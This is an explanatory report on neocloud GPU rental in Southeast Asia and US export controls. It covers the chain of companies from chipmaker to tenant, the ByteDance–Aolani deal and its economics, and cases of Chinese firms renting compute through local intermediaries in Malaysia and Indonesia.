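# Neoclouds and the gray market for GPU compute in Asia: who supplies AI training capacity and how customers are checked

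## From chip to user: the companies in the chain and the rules that bind them

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, either by the hour or on multi-year contracts. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia makes most of them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. Chinese technology companies have responded in part by renting computing power in other countries, much of it in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026, US law did not require a licence for this in most cases. The arrangement puts a chain of companies between the chipmaker and the final user, and a company in the middle may not know who that user is.

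*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. This count does not separate Chinese owners from Chinese customers, which US export law long treated very differently.

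### What a neocloud is

The large, general-purpose cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google. They hold more than 60% of the cloud market, according to ABI Research's *Profiling Seven Leading Neocloud Companies* (2025), and they sell storage, databases and hundreds of other services besides computing power. Neoclouds sell little except GPU time. Verdict, a technology news site, puts their prices at between a seventh and a half of hyperscalers' prices. Many neoclouds began as cryptocurrency miners. They already had GPUs and knew how to run them, and they turned to AI when the crypto market cooled. CoreWeave, the best-known American neocloud, started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto.

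Estimates of the size of the business vary widely. ABI Research puts neoclouds' GPU rental revenue at $42 billion in 2025, while Verdict cites another firm's estimate of $5.7 billion for the whole GPU rental market that year.

Neoclouds depend on very few customers. Microsoft alone accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Verdict. The industry calls such a customer an anchor tenant, meaning a large client whose long contract pays for most of a cluster and secures bank financing for it. A hyperscaler can turn away a doubtful client with little loss of revenue, but a young neocloud that rejects its anchor tenant may have no business left. The neocloud often has to decide for itself whether that client is acceptable.

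One Asian example is Bitdeer, a Singapore company spun out of the Chinese cryptocurrency-mining group Bitmain, with sites in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Europe and North America. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Bitdeer* that they tried to rent a GPU from the company for a review of cloud providers but could not pass its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. They did get access to its Malaysian servers for a later test, in April 2026. A neocloud can therefore run strict checks on strangers who sign up through its website, but the episode doesn't show how any provider treats a client who wants ten thousand chips. Sharon AI, which ABI Research calls Australia's leading neocloud, places its equipment in other companies' data centres. The US put Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud and former Nvidia partner, on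 a blacklist in November 2026.

### One server on its way to a user

As many as nine parties may be involved with a single eight-GPU server bound for a data centre in Malaysia, although one company often fills two or three of the roles.

The chipmaker sells GPUs to a server maker it knows well, but it relies mainly on others for information about companies further along the chain. Nvidia already had a rule against selling to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. According to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), companies that sell Nvidia chips went further in November 2026 and told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity was going to Chinese renters. How well either condition works depends on how well the neocloud knows its customers.

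The server maker sells the machine to a buyer and should hold the most complete file on that buyer of any company in the chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out what the file should contain in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The seller should ask where the server will be located, whether the buyer plans to use it, stock it, resell it or rent it out, and where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters. Nearly all of this information comes from the buyer, and the seller has to judge whether it is consistent.

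The buyer may be the neocloud or a trader. *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers* (Ho, July 2026) reported that middlemen had become the second-largest group of buyers in Southeast Asia, where the e-commerce company Shopee and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL were among the biggest names in the market. When a trader buys, the server maker's records may list only the trader unless someone asks who the next customer is.

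A lender often puts up much of the money, and it reads the rental contract closely because the rent repays the loan. ABI Research notes that a $19 billion deal with Microsoft underpins the financing of Nebius, a Dutch neocloud. A lender may therefore know more about the anchor tenant than the server maker does, but it is checking whether the tenant will pay.

The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling. It knows the neocloud, the number of racks and the electricity they draw, and it controls who enters the building. It cannot see what the machines compute or for whom. BIS advised sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can power the servers. It also advised them to visit the site or send an auditor. Such a visit shows whether the hardware exists and is at the location listed in the paperwork.

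The neocloud comes next and sees more than anyone above it in the chain. It has the tenant's signature and bank details, and it can record how many GPUs the tenant uses, for how long, and from which network addresses people log in. It may not see what the tenant runs on those GPUs. The company whose 2008 enquiry led to the founding US opinion on cloud computing told BIS that a provider could not see the application a customer was running.

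Some neoclouds rent capacity to resellers. ABI Research describes "asset-light" providers that own no hardware and rent out GPUs they have rented from others. The owner of the chips may then know only the reseller.

The chain ends with the tenant, which signs the rental contract, and the end customer, for whom the computing is done. They may be the same company. If they are not, the tenant knows who the end customer is, but everyone else must rely on the tenant to tell them or on what compliance officers call red flags, which are reasons to ask more questions before going ahead. Examples include a very large order from a new company with no history and a customer that will not name its parent company.

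### The rules before November 2026

US law put most of its duties on companies at the top of this chain, although those at the bottom knew most about the users. The duties fell there because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Someone in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia receives none of these.

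BIS had taken that view long before AI chips became a concern. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS concluded that the provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. However, controlled software or technical manuals sent along with the service would still count as exports, and a US provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly help with certain missile work or with chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot avoid the licence requirement by ignoring signs of such use.

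The opinion, a short letter, dealt with "grid computing" and customers who ran pre-set programs on pooled machines. BIS considered a related question about cloud-based software stores in 2014 and kept its position, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion therefore became the legal basis for renting out clusters of thousands of GPUs.

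Rules on the chips themselves tightened over the same years. BIS introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China), even if the buyer's own address was elsewhere. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore could not take delivery without a licence, but it could rent the chips from a Singapore company with a Singaporean parent, which did not need one.

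For about a year, some sellers were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. The outgoing Biden administration had moved it into a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had been in force throughout. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators did not, for the time being, have to stop using chips they already had.

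BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to ship chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be under 21,000, and its memory bandwidth is also capped. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The presumption of refusal stayed for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so on paper such a company had a better chance of getting H200s into Shanghai than into its own office in Singapore.

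Under the January rule, the applicant also had to list remote users located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia and several other countries, and the recipient had to screen out anyone not allowed access. No general rule required as much of a neocloud in Malaysia.

Renting out chips always carried some legal risk. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Foreign companies that did such training could be put on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule. Companies on the list may not receive US-controlled items without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Companion guidance told chip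 sellers to treat a cloud provider as a red flag if it could not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that these documents were not official rules, though the firm expected BIS to hold a lack of diligence against a company when setting penalties. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* likewise concludes that, in practice, a seller who learned that the chips would train a Chinese customer's models had to investigate further. Sellers therefore had good reason to ask who a neocloud's users were, although the neocloud had no general duty to find out.

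In July 2026, US controls still did not generally stop data centres from selling remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves needed a licence, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026, was meant to change that. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) explained the bill with the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre. Before the Senate had voted, BIS issued an interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026, meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments. In the same document, BIS made claims about the legality of older deals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "significant but contestable", so lawyers may yet argue over some contracts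 that both sides thought lawful when they signed.

### Disclosed rental, unclear rental and smuggling

News reports that Chinese firms "skirt" or "circumvent" US chip restrictions may fairly describe the effect on policy, but those words don't establish whether anyone broke a rule. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, described American hyperscalers openly offering Chinese clients Nvidia servers outside China. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to "circumvent" US restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, however, states that leasing from a foreign-owned data centre abroad was legal even with a Chinese end user.

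In a disclosed rental, the neocloud knows who the Chinese customer is, and often the lender and the chip seller do too. The chips stay at the location listed in the export documents. Under the old rules, the main legal questions were whether the neocloud's ultimate parent company was Chinese and whether anyone knew of a military use.

In an unclear rental, the chips are also not moved, but the company on the contract may not be the one that benefits. OECD's *Chinese Firms Bypass US Sanctions to Secure Nvidia H100 AI Compute* (2024), an automated summary of press coverage, describes anonymous middlemen who helped Chinese firms rent servers in Brisbane. Such an arrangement can be entirely lawful, but making a false statement to the seller about who will use the chips is an offence, whether or not the rental would have needed a licence. Lawful and unlawful rentals of this kind look the same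 to an outsider. The term "gray market" covers both these unclear rentals and sales outside the chipmaker's approved channels.

Smuggling means that the chips themselves cross a border illegally. US prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases involving Southeast Asia, and *5G CATS* (2026) describes two of them. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals living in California with shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China through the same two countries with false end-user documents. These are charges, and the October indictment has not yet been tested in court.

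A check for missing hardware will often fail to identify who is using it. An inspector who counts servers in a data hall in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can discover that two hundred are missing, but he can't learn who is logged in, even if every server is there. To find out, he would need the rental contract, the tenant's ownership records and the neocloud's logs, which a freight investigator has no reason to request.

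### Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong

Much of the paperwork is done in Singapore. A foreign owner can set up a company there quickly, the courts and banks are used to cross-border contracts, and a Singapore address reassures suppliers. The city has little room for data centers, so a Singapore neocloud often runs its servers elsewhere, as Bitdeer does with some of its own. Singapore companies must record who controls them, in a register open to the authorities but not to the public. A supplier checking a customer therefore generally has to ask the company to identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.

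Malaysia has the land and power for data centres, and Johor is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, close enough for engineers to commute and for data to travel with almost no delay. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and approved only a selected few when it resumed in 2022, which pushed construction to Johor. The Malaysian parties are therefore mostly landlords, utilities and operators. They can say a good deal about the hardware but much less about a tenant whose contract, bank and directors are all in Singapore or further away. Until November 2026, a seller could ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia without a licence, provided the buyer had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

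Hong Kong also has easy company registration and many electronics traders, and it appears in some of the same ownership and payment chains. But Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so advanced chips need a licence to go there, and a company headquartered in Hong Kong counts as Chinese wherever its servers are. A Singapore buyer with a Hong Kong parent therefore falls under different rules, though an ordinary commercial check might treat that ownership as routine.

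### Why the end customer matters

Governments have few ways to influence advanced AI, but computing power is easier to control than algorithms and data, which can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can keep people from using them, their capacity can be measured, and only a few companies make the chips. Rental mainly weakens the ability to exclude people, because nobody can shut out a customer without knowing who it is. A data centre in Johor is just as visible when its capacity is rented out, and its chips are as easy to count and still come from Nvidia.

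The amount of computing power involved need not be large to matter. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China would own less than 5% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, and that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's total. The percentage is high because China starts from a small base. If it owns five units for every hundred in the United States, renting three more is a 60% increase. King says the amount actually rented is unknown.

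*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes a reasonable case that renting out chips gives governments more control than selling them. Sellers lose control of chips sold abroad, but rented chips stay with a provider that can keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut them off. The paper presents cloud providers as a more precise instrument than export controls on hardware. The argument holds only if providers do these things, which US export law did not generally require before November 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same gap in export controls, which assume that someone can verify the end user after a sale and keep restricted parties off the cloud but provide no means of doing either.

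Timing also limits the argument. A training run produces a file of model weights, which the customer can copy and run on other machines. A provider that discovers the real end customer six months into a contract can stop the next run, but the customer already has the model from the last one.

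## ByteDance and Aolani Cloud: renting to a known Chinese customer

ByteDance's deal with Aolani Cloud, a small neocloud, is the best-documented disclosed rental in the region. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani. According to Reuters' summary of the article, the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani operated about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. Aolani knew who its customer was, and the published accounts accuse neither company of breaking any rules.

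### Who owned, supplied and used the chips

A group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. One of them was K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture-capital firm. Aolani had leased servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. The new order was for 500 rack-sized systems of 72 chips each. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani would buy the systems through Aivres, a server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, and would own and operate them. These accounts don't name the landlord or the ByteDance group company that would sign as tenant.

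Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was paying for the hardware, although someone had reportedly made the first payments. A company with $100 million of hardware can't buy 25 times as much from its own funds, so the money had to come from shareholders, banks, supplier credit or rent paid in advance. Advance rent is especially worth asking about when checking such a deal, because a tenant that prepays for most of a cluster takes on much of an owner's financial risk even though another company holds the title.

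Aolani told the Journal that it followed all export rules and that its customers did not own the chips or have claims over them. Ownership mattered because a sale to ByteDance would have needed a US licence wherever the chips were located. Ownership also makes Aolani's own shareholders important, because the headquarters test applies to the ultimate parent. Press accounts name only one investor, K3 Ventures, and a careful seller would have wanted the full list.

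ByteDance could finance the Malaysian cluster without a neocloud, but it lacked a headquarters outside China, which Aolani could offer. In 2026 ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan from nearly 30 banks, according to Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion*. The loan was almost twelve times the cost of the cluster.

The Journal's sources said ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research outside China and to meet demand from customers abroad. That is plausible because, according to The Decoder, ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. But research done in Malaysia can be used in products anywhere, and the reported terms did not limit where ByteDance could use the resulting models.

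### What the reported checks covered

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its field operations, finance and compliance teams evaluate and clear every cloud partner before it can receive products, directly or through a server maker. Aolani was a top-tier partner and had presumably passed this check. Nvidia's statement does not mention the partners' own customers.

Two of the red flags in BIS's guidance were present. Aolani was a young company placing an enormous order, and it could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. The first had an innocent explanation, since a large customer was waiting for the chips. The second raised the question, under the May 2025 policy statement, of whether ByteDance would use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. ByteDance was on neither the Entity List nor the US list of military end users, according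 to Tom's Hardware. Those lists take a few minutes to check, but they don't show what a model will be used for. The press accounts do not mention whether Nvidia, Aivres or Aolani asked ByteDance about its intended uses.

Tom's Hardware also describes BIS as "on board", but quotes no official and cites no licence. Its article explains that shipments of these chips to Malaysia did not usually need a licence, so BIS may have had nothing to approve.

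Nvidia has its own rule against supplying neoclouds that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. It isn't clear whether that rule applied in March. If it did, Aolani would have struggled to meet it, because a cluster worth 25 times its existing hardware was meant for a single Chinese customer.

### What a chip has to earn

The figures in the Journal's report allow a rough estimate of what the provider must charge. At $2.5 billion for 36,000 chips, each chip costs about $69,400, including its share of the surrounding rack. To recover that over four years, or about 35,000 hours, the provider must earn an average of $1.98 per chip per hour. If customers pay for 90% of the hours, it must charge $2.20 for each of them, and if they pay for only 50%, it must charge $3.96.

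The provider also pays for interest and electricity. If it borrows the whole sum at 10% and repays it in equal monthly instalments over the four years, interest adds about 43 cents to the cost of every GPU-hour, whether or not that hour is sold. Aolani's later figures of roughly 100 megawatts for 48,000 GPUs imply about 2 kilowatts per GPU. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs around 20 cents per GPU-hour.

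| Share of hours sold | Price needed to recover the chip | Price needed with interest at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.20 | $2.68 |
| 70% | $2.83 | $3.45 |
| 50% | $3.96 | $4.83 |

The provider must earn roughly $2.60 for each hour of a chip's life to cover its costs, including electricity but not the building or staff. Dividing that by a quoted rental price gives the share of hours it must sell to break even. At $4 an hour, that share is about two-thirds. At $2.50, the provider can't break even within four years, even if it sells every hour.

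Neither company has published the rent ByteDance agreed to pay, and GPU rental quotes vary with the chip, provider and contract length. At an example price of $3 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 36,000 chips with 90% of its hours sold would bring in about $850 million a year, just enough to cover these costs. With half its hours sold, it would bring in about $470 million and fall about $350 million short.

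The assumed lifetime matters nearly as much. Spreading the chip's cost over six years lowers it from $1.98 to $1.32 an hour, which makes the business look far safer. But the provider then has to rent out six-year-old chips in competition with several newer generations. According to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), Nvidia has offered some customers "residual-value support", which would protect them or their lenders if used hardware were worth less than expected.

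### Why a small provider needs an anchor tenant

Filling 36,000 chips with small customers would be slow. If each rented 64 chips, Aolani would need about 500 customers to sell 90% of its capacity, and it would have to keep replacing those that left. Renting the whole cluster to one customer avoids both problems. Such contracts usually require the customer to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so the customer bears the risk of idle hours and a bank can lend against the promised rent.

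Nscale, a British neocloud, also supplied ByteDance, giving it access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway. Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, a larger share than Microsoft's at CoreWeave, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The contract helped Nscale win deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, so an investor reading them would not have learned that the company Nscale depended on was Chinese.

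Such dependence makes it expensive to refuse a customer, and the expense grows over time. A neocloud that turns down an anchor tenant before ordering chips loses a prospective deal. Once the chips are delivered, Aolani's planned cluster would have to earn about $1.7 million a day to recover their cost. Three months without a tenant would cost around $156 million, more than Aolani's total assets in March. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest, as AsiaOne reports.

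In March 2026 Aolani had no clear legal ground for refusing ByteDance. It would face a harder decision if it later learned, for instance, that a model trained on its chips was meant for military use. Acting on that would mean giving up most of its income, and the people judging the evidence would also owe the bank. A provider in this position should therefore resolve its doubts before it orders hardware and write a right to suspend service into the contract, though it would still be tempted to give the customer the benefit of the doubt when evidence was weak.

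A guarantee from someone other than the tenant could help a neocloud afford to turn a customer away. According to *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026), Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud backed by Nvidia, has a six-year contract under which Nvidia will buy up to 100 megawatts of any capacity Zankore can't sell. The contract also gives Nvidia a financial interest in keeping the cluster full, which is in tension with its role in vetting partners.

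### What has happened to the plan

Aolani announced its own arrangement with Nvidia on 21 September 2026. *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026), a company press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, described revenue sharing and credit support for cloud services across Southeast Asia. Aolani expected to install 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000. The release did not mention ByteDance.

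Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the March plan. Subtracting the 22,000 new chips leaves about 26,000, fewer than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. Aolani may have scaled back the plan, or some of ByteDance's chips may be among the new ones. The press release doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't separate installed chips from planned ones.

In October Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, to start operating from the second half of 2027. It had committed to about 80 megawatts there in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At 2 kilowatts a chip, 500 megawatts would power around 250,000 GPUs, which would cost about $17 billion at the March price. Letters of intent usually do not oblige anyone to spend that money. Aolani said the capacity would serve global hyperscalers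 and AI companies as well as local demand.

Weeks later, Aolani's banks stopped work on a much smaller loan, a $480 million facility to buy GPUs for ByteDance to use in a Malaysian data centre. Aolani had already begun inviting lenders to join when the United States announced the remote-access rule on 16 November. Bankers at five lenders then discussed withdrawing or declining to join, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). DBS, the Singapore bank arranging the loan, declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders so that the project could go ahead in full compliance. Such a deal now requires US licences both to buy the chips and to rent them to ByteDance on this scale.

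At $69,400 a chip, $480 million would pay for about 6,900 chips, less than a fifth of the March plan. The reports do not link the loan to a particular part of the plan. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that in late November the loan was still among four financings, together worth $7.8 billion, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, and that none had been reported cancelled.

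### Chinese demand in Southeast Asia

Aolani's deal was large, but ByteDance was also discussing more than 7,000 B200s at a data centre in Indonesia. The Financial Times had reported in late 2025 that both ByteDance and Alibaba were training their models in the region, and a year later it reported on Tencent. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the newspaper's account, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), Nscale's deals include one that will give Tencent 6,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in Indonesia.

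Chinese companies are also building and running data centres there. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. At an industry fair in Hong Kong in July, its reporters saw Chinese operators and suppliers of cooling and power equipment alongside exhibitors from all three countries. A Chinese-owned operator could not receive advanced Nvidia chips without a licence, but it could lease buildings and power to a neocloud that could receive them. Counts of "Chinese" data centres therefore mix sites where Chinese companies run the computing with sites where they only supply the buildings and power.

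The New York Times figure of 29 out of 85 large data centres has this problem, and it does not show what share of computing power Chinese firms rented. Faisal adds that American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion by the end of September in companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region. One is Bridge Data Centres, which the US investment firm Bain Capital helped set up in 2017. It opened a Malaysian site for ByteDance in 2022 and raised about $2.8 billion from international banks in 2025.

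A figure from the bank Natixis looks much smaller. Of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, $3.6 billion went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants, AsiaOne reports. Bridge's financing alone would take up most of that $3.6 billion. Natixis probably left out American-owned landlords with Chinese tenants, so its figure is a poor measure of total Chinese demand.

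The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market for the latest US chips. That may well be right, but none of these figures measures it directly. Measuring it would require the number of GPUs and the end customer for each rental contract, which providers rarely publish. Nvidia's sales figures don't help much either. Sales billed to Singapore once made up nearly a quarter of its quarterly revenue, but a billing address doesn't show where the chips went or who used them.

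### Lawful rental and the purpose of the controls

The legal case for the Aolani deal is strong. Under the plan, the chips would go to a company with no reported Chinese parent, in a country where no export licence was needed, and stay there. ByteDance would receive only a service, which BIS did not treat as an export. Nvidia told the Journal that the rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design", which is a generous reading of the 2009 opinion. Still, BIS revised its chip controls several times without changing its position on such services, and its narrow warning of May 2025 suggests that it would tolerate civilian training for Chinese customers.

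Nvidia also made a commercial argument, telling Tom's Hardware that supplying such clouds would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States and that shutting American companies out of Asia would give the market to foreign competitors. Renting a whole cluster from a neocloud was an ordinary way to buy computing power, as Microsoft's contracts with CoreWeave show. American hyperscalers also openly rented Nvidia servers abroad to Chinese clients.

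Bankers considered such deals less routine. In January 2026, ten months before the new rule, The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026) described a loan of about $300 million that had been under discussion for at least four months. PaleBlueDot AI, a Silicon Valley company, wanted the money to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Tokyo, where the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu would use them. The bankers worried about Washington's reaction even though the chips were going to an American company's site in an allied country.

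Renting arguably defeated the purpose of the controls. Washington had refused to let China have Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. In November 2025 it also blocked a slower version that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers, according to The Decoder. Four months later ByteDance was arranging to use 36,000 full-strength Blackwell chips. If the controls were meant to slow Chinese companies' training of advanced models, it makes little difference whether the servers are in Johor or Shanghai. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) calls this a central weakness of rules that restrict where chips go and not necessarily who uses them.

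Tencent's president, Martin Lau, gave some of the best evidence for this view. Faisal reports that Lau told investors in November that the new restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. Tencent would have little reason to tell investors this unless foreign capacity mattered to it.

But the United States was loosening its direct controls at the same time. In January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder, and BIS had just opened a route to licences for that class of chip. In raw processing power, 36,000 B200s equal roughly 80,000 H200s, so those imports, if they all arrived, would amount to about five times the Aolani cluster. This comparison understates the B200's advantage in training large models, because Blackwell racks link 72 chips closely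 enough to work almost as one machine. Even so, by allowing hundreds of thousands of H200s into China, the United States was no longer trying to keep all advanced computing power from Chinese companies. Its narrower aim was to keep the newest generation of chips from them, and Aolani's deal undercut that aim.

Identity checks could not have resolved this conflict. Aolani knew from the start that its customer was ByteDance, and until November 2026 US law gave it no general reason to reject ByteDance on that basis. A better check might have covered what ByteDance intended to train, who was financing the chips and whether ByteDance could pass the capacity on to others.

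## Tenants that sign through local companies: two cases from Malaysia and Indonesia

Aolani knew that ByteDance would use its chips. In two smaller deals that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, the Chinese customer was harder to identify from the paperwork. In Malaysia, a Chinese AI developer rented servers through a local company with local directors. In Indonesia, a telecoms company bought servers that a Shanghai start-up had already agreed to rent. An outsider who saw only the Malaysian rental contract, or only the Indonesian purchase order, would have found a Southeast Asian company and no obvious Chinese customer. Nobody has shown either arrangement to be unlawful.

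### The hard drives in Kuala Lumpur

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. As Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025), the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre, which would contain about 2,400 GPUs if they were standard eight-GPU machines. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

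They flew because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes takes about 74 days. US controls applied to the chips but not to ordinary training data. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, told Asia Times that Chinese companies could not import the chips but could send their data abroad, train a model there and bring it back. GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, so GDS can profit from the business he described.

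Huang and Lin do not say which Nvidia chips the servers contained. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysian data centres not impacted by Nvidia chip uproar* (2025), the Malaysian firm MIDF Research believed they were older than the GB200 and found this reassuring. The chips' age should not have been much comfort, because the United States had barred exports of the older A100 and H100 to China since 2022.

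The developer used two companies to rent from the same data centre. In July 2024 it used a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit the end users of AI chips more strictly, and late that year the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur, and a registry document lists three Malaysian citizens as its directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Huang and Lin don't quote the rental contract, but their account implies that the Kuala Lumpur company was the tenant by March 2025.

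The data centre knew who was behind the new signatory, since it had worked with the developer for months and had proposed the change itself. But the new signatory could have misled Nvidia and its vendors. An auditor who asked for a list of tenants would have seen a Singapore company in 2024 and a Malaysian one a few months later, with nothing in the second name to connect them. Huang and Lin rely partly on people involved in the trips, and they name neither the developer nor the data centre, so outsiders can't look up the registry entry or ask the data centre for its account.

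Whether anyone broke US law depends largely on what the data centre told its suppliers. The rental did not usually require a licence, but giving a supplier a false answer about end users would have been an offence. Huang and Lin do not report what the suppliers asked or how the data centre answered, and they conclude that the layers of intermediaries make it unclear whether anyone is violating US rules or guidance. Asia Times later wrote that the Journal had found no apparent violation of any law, which is a firmer conclusion than Huang and Lin's article supports.

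### What Malaysia investigated

Malaysia's trade ministry responded within a week. Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips* reported its statement of 18 June 2025, which said the ministry was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. The ministry also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law, which made a violation look unlikely. It advised companies to follow other countries' export controls where these affected their international business, to avoid sanctions.

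Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing required Chinese firms to obey local laws and opposed pressure on other countries to limit their cooperation with China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

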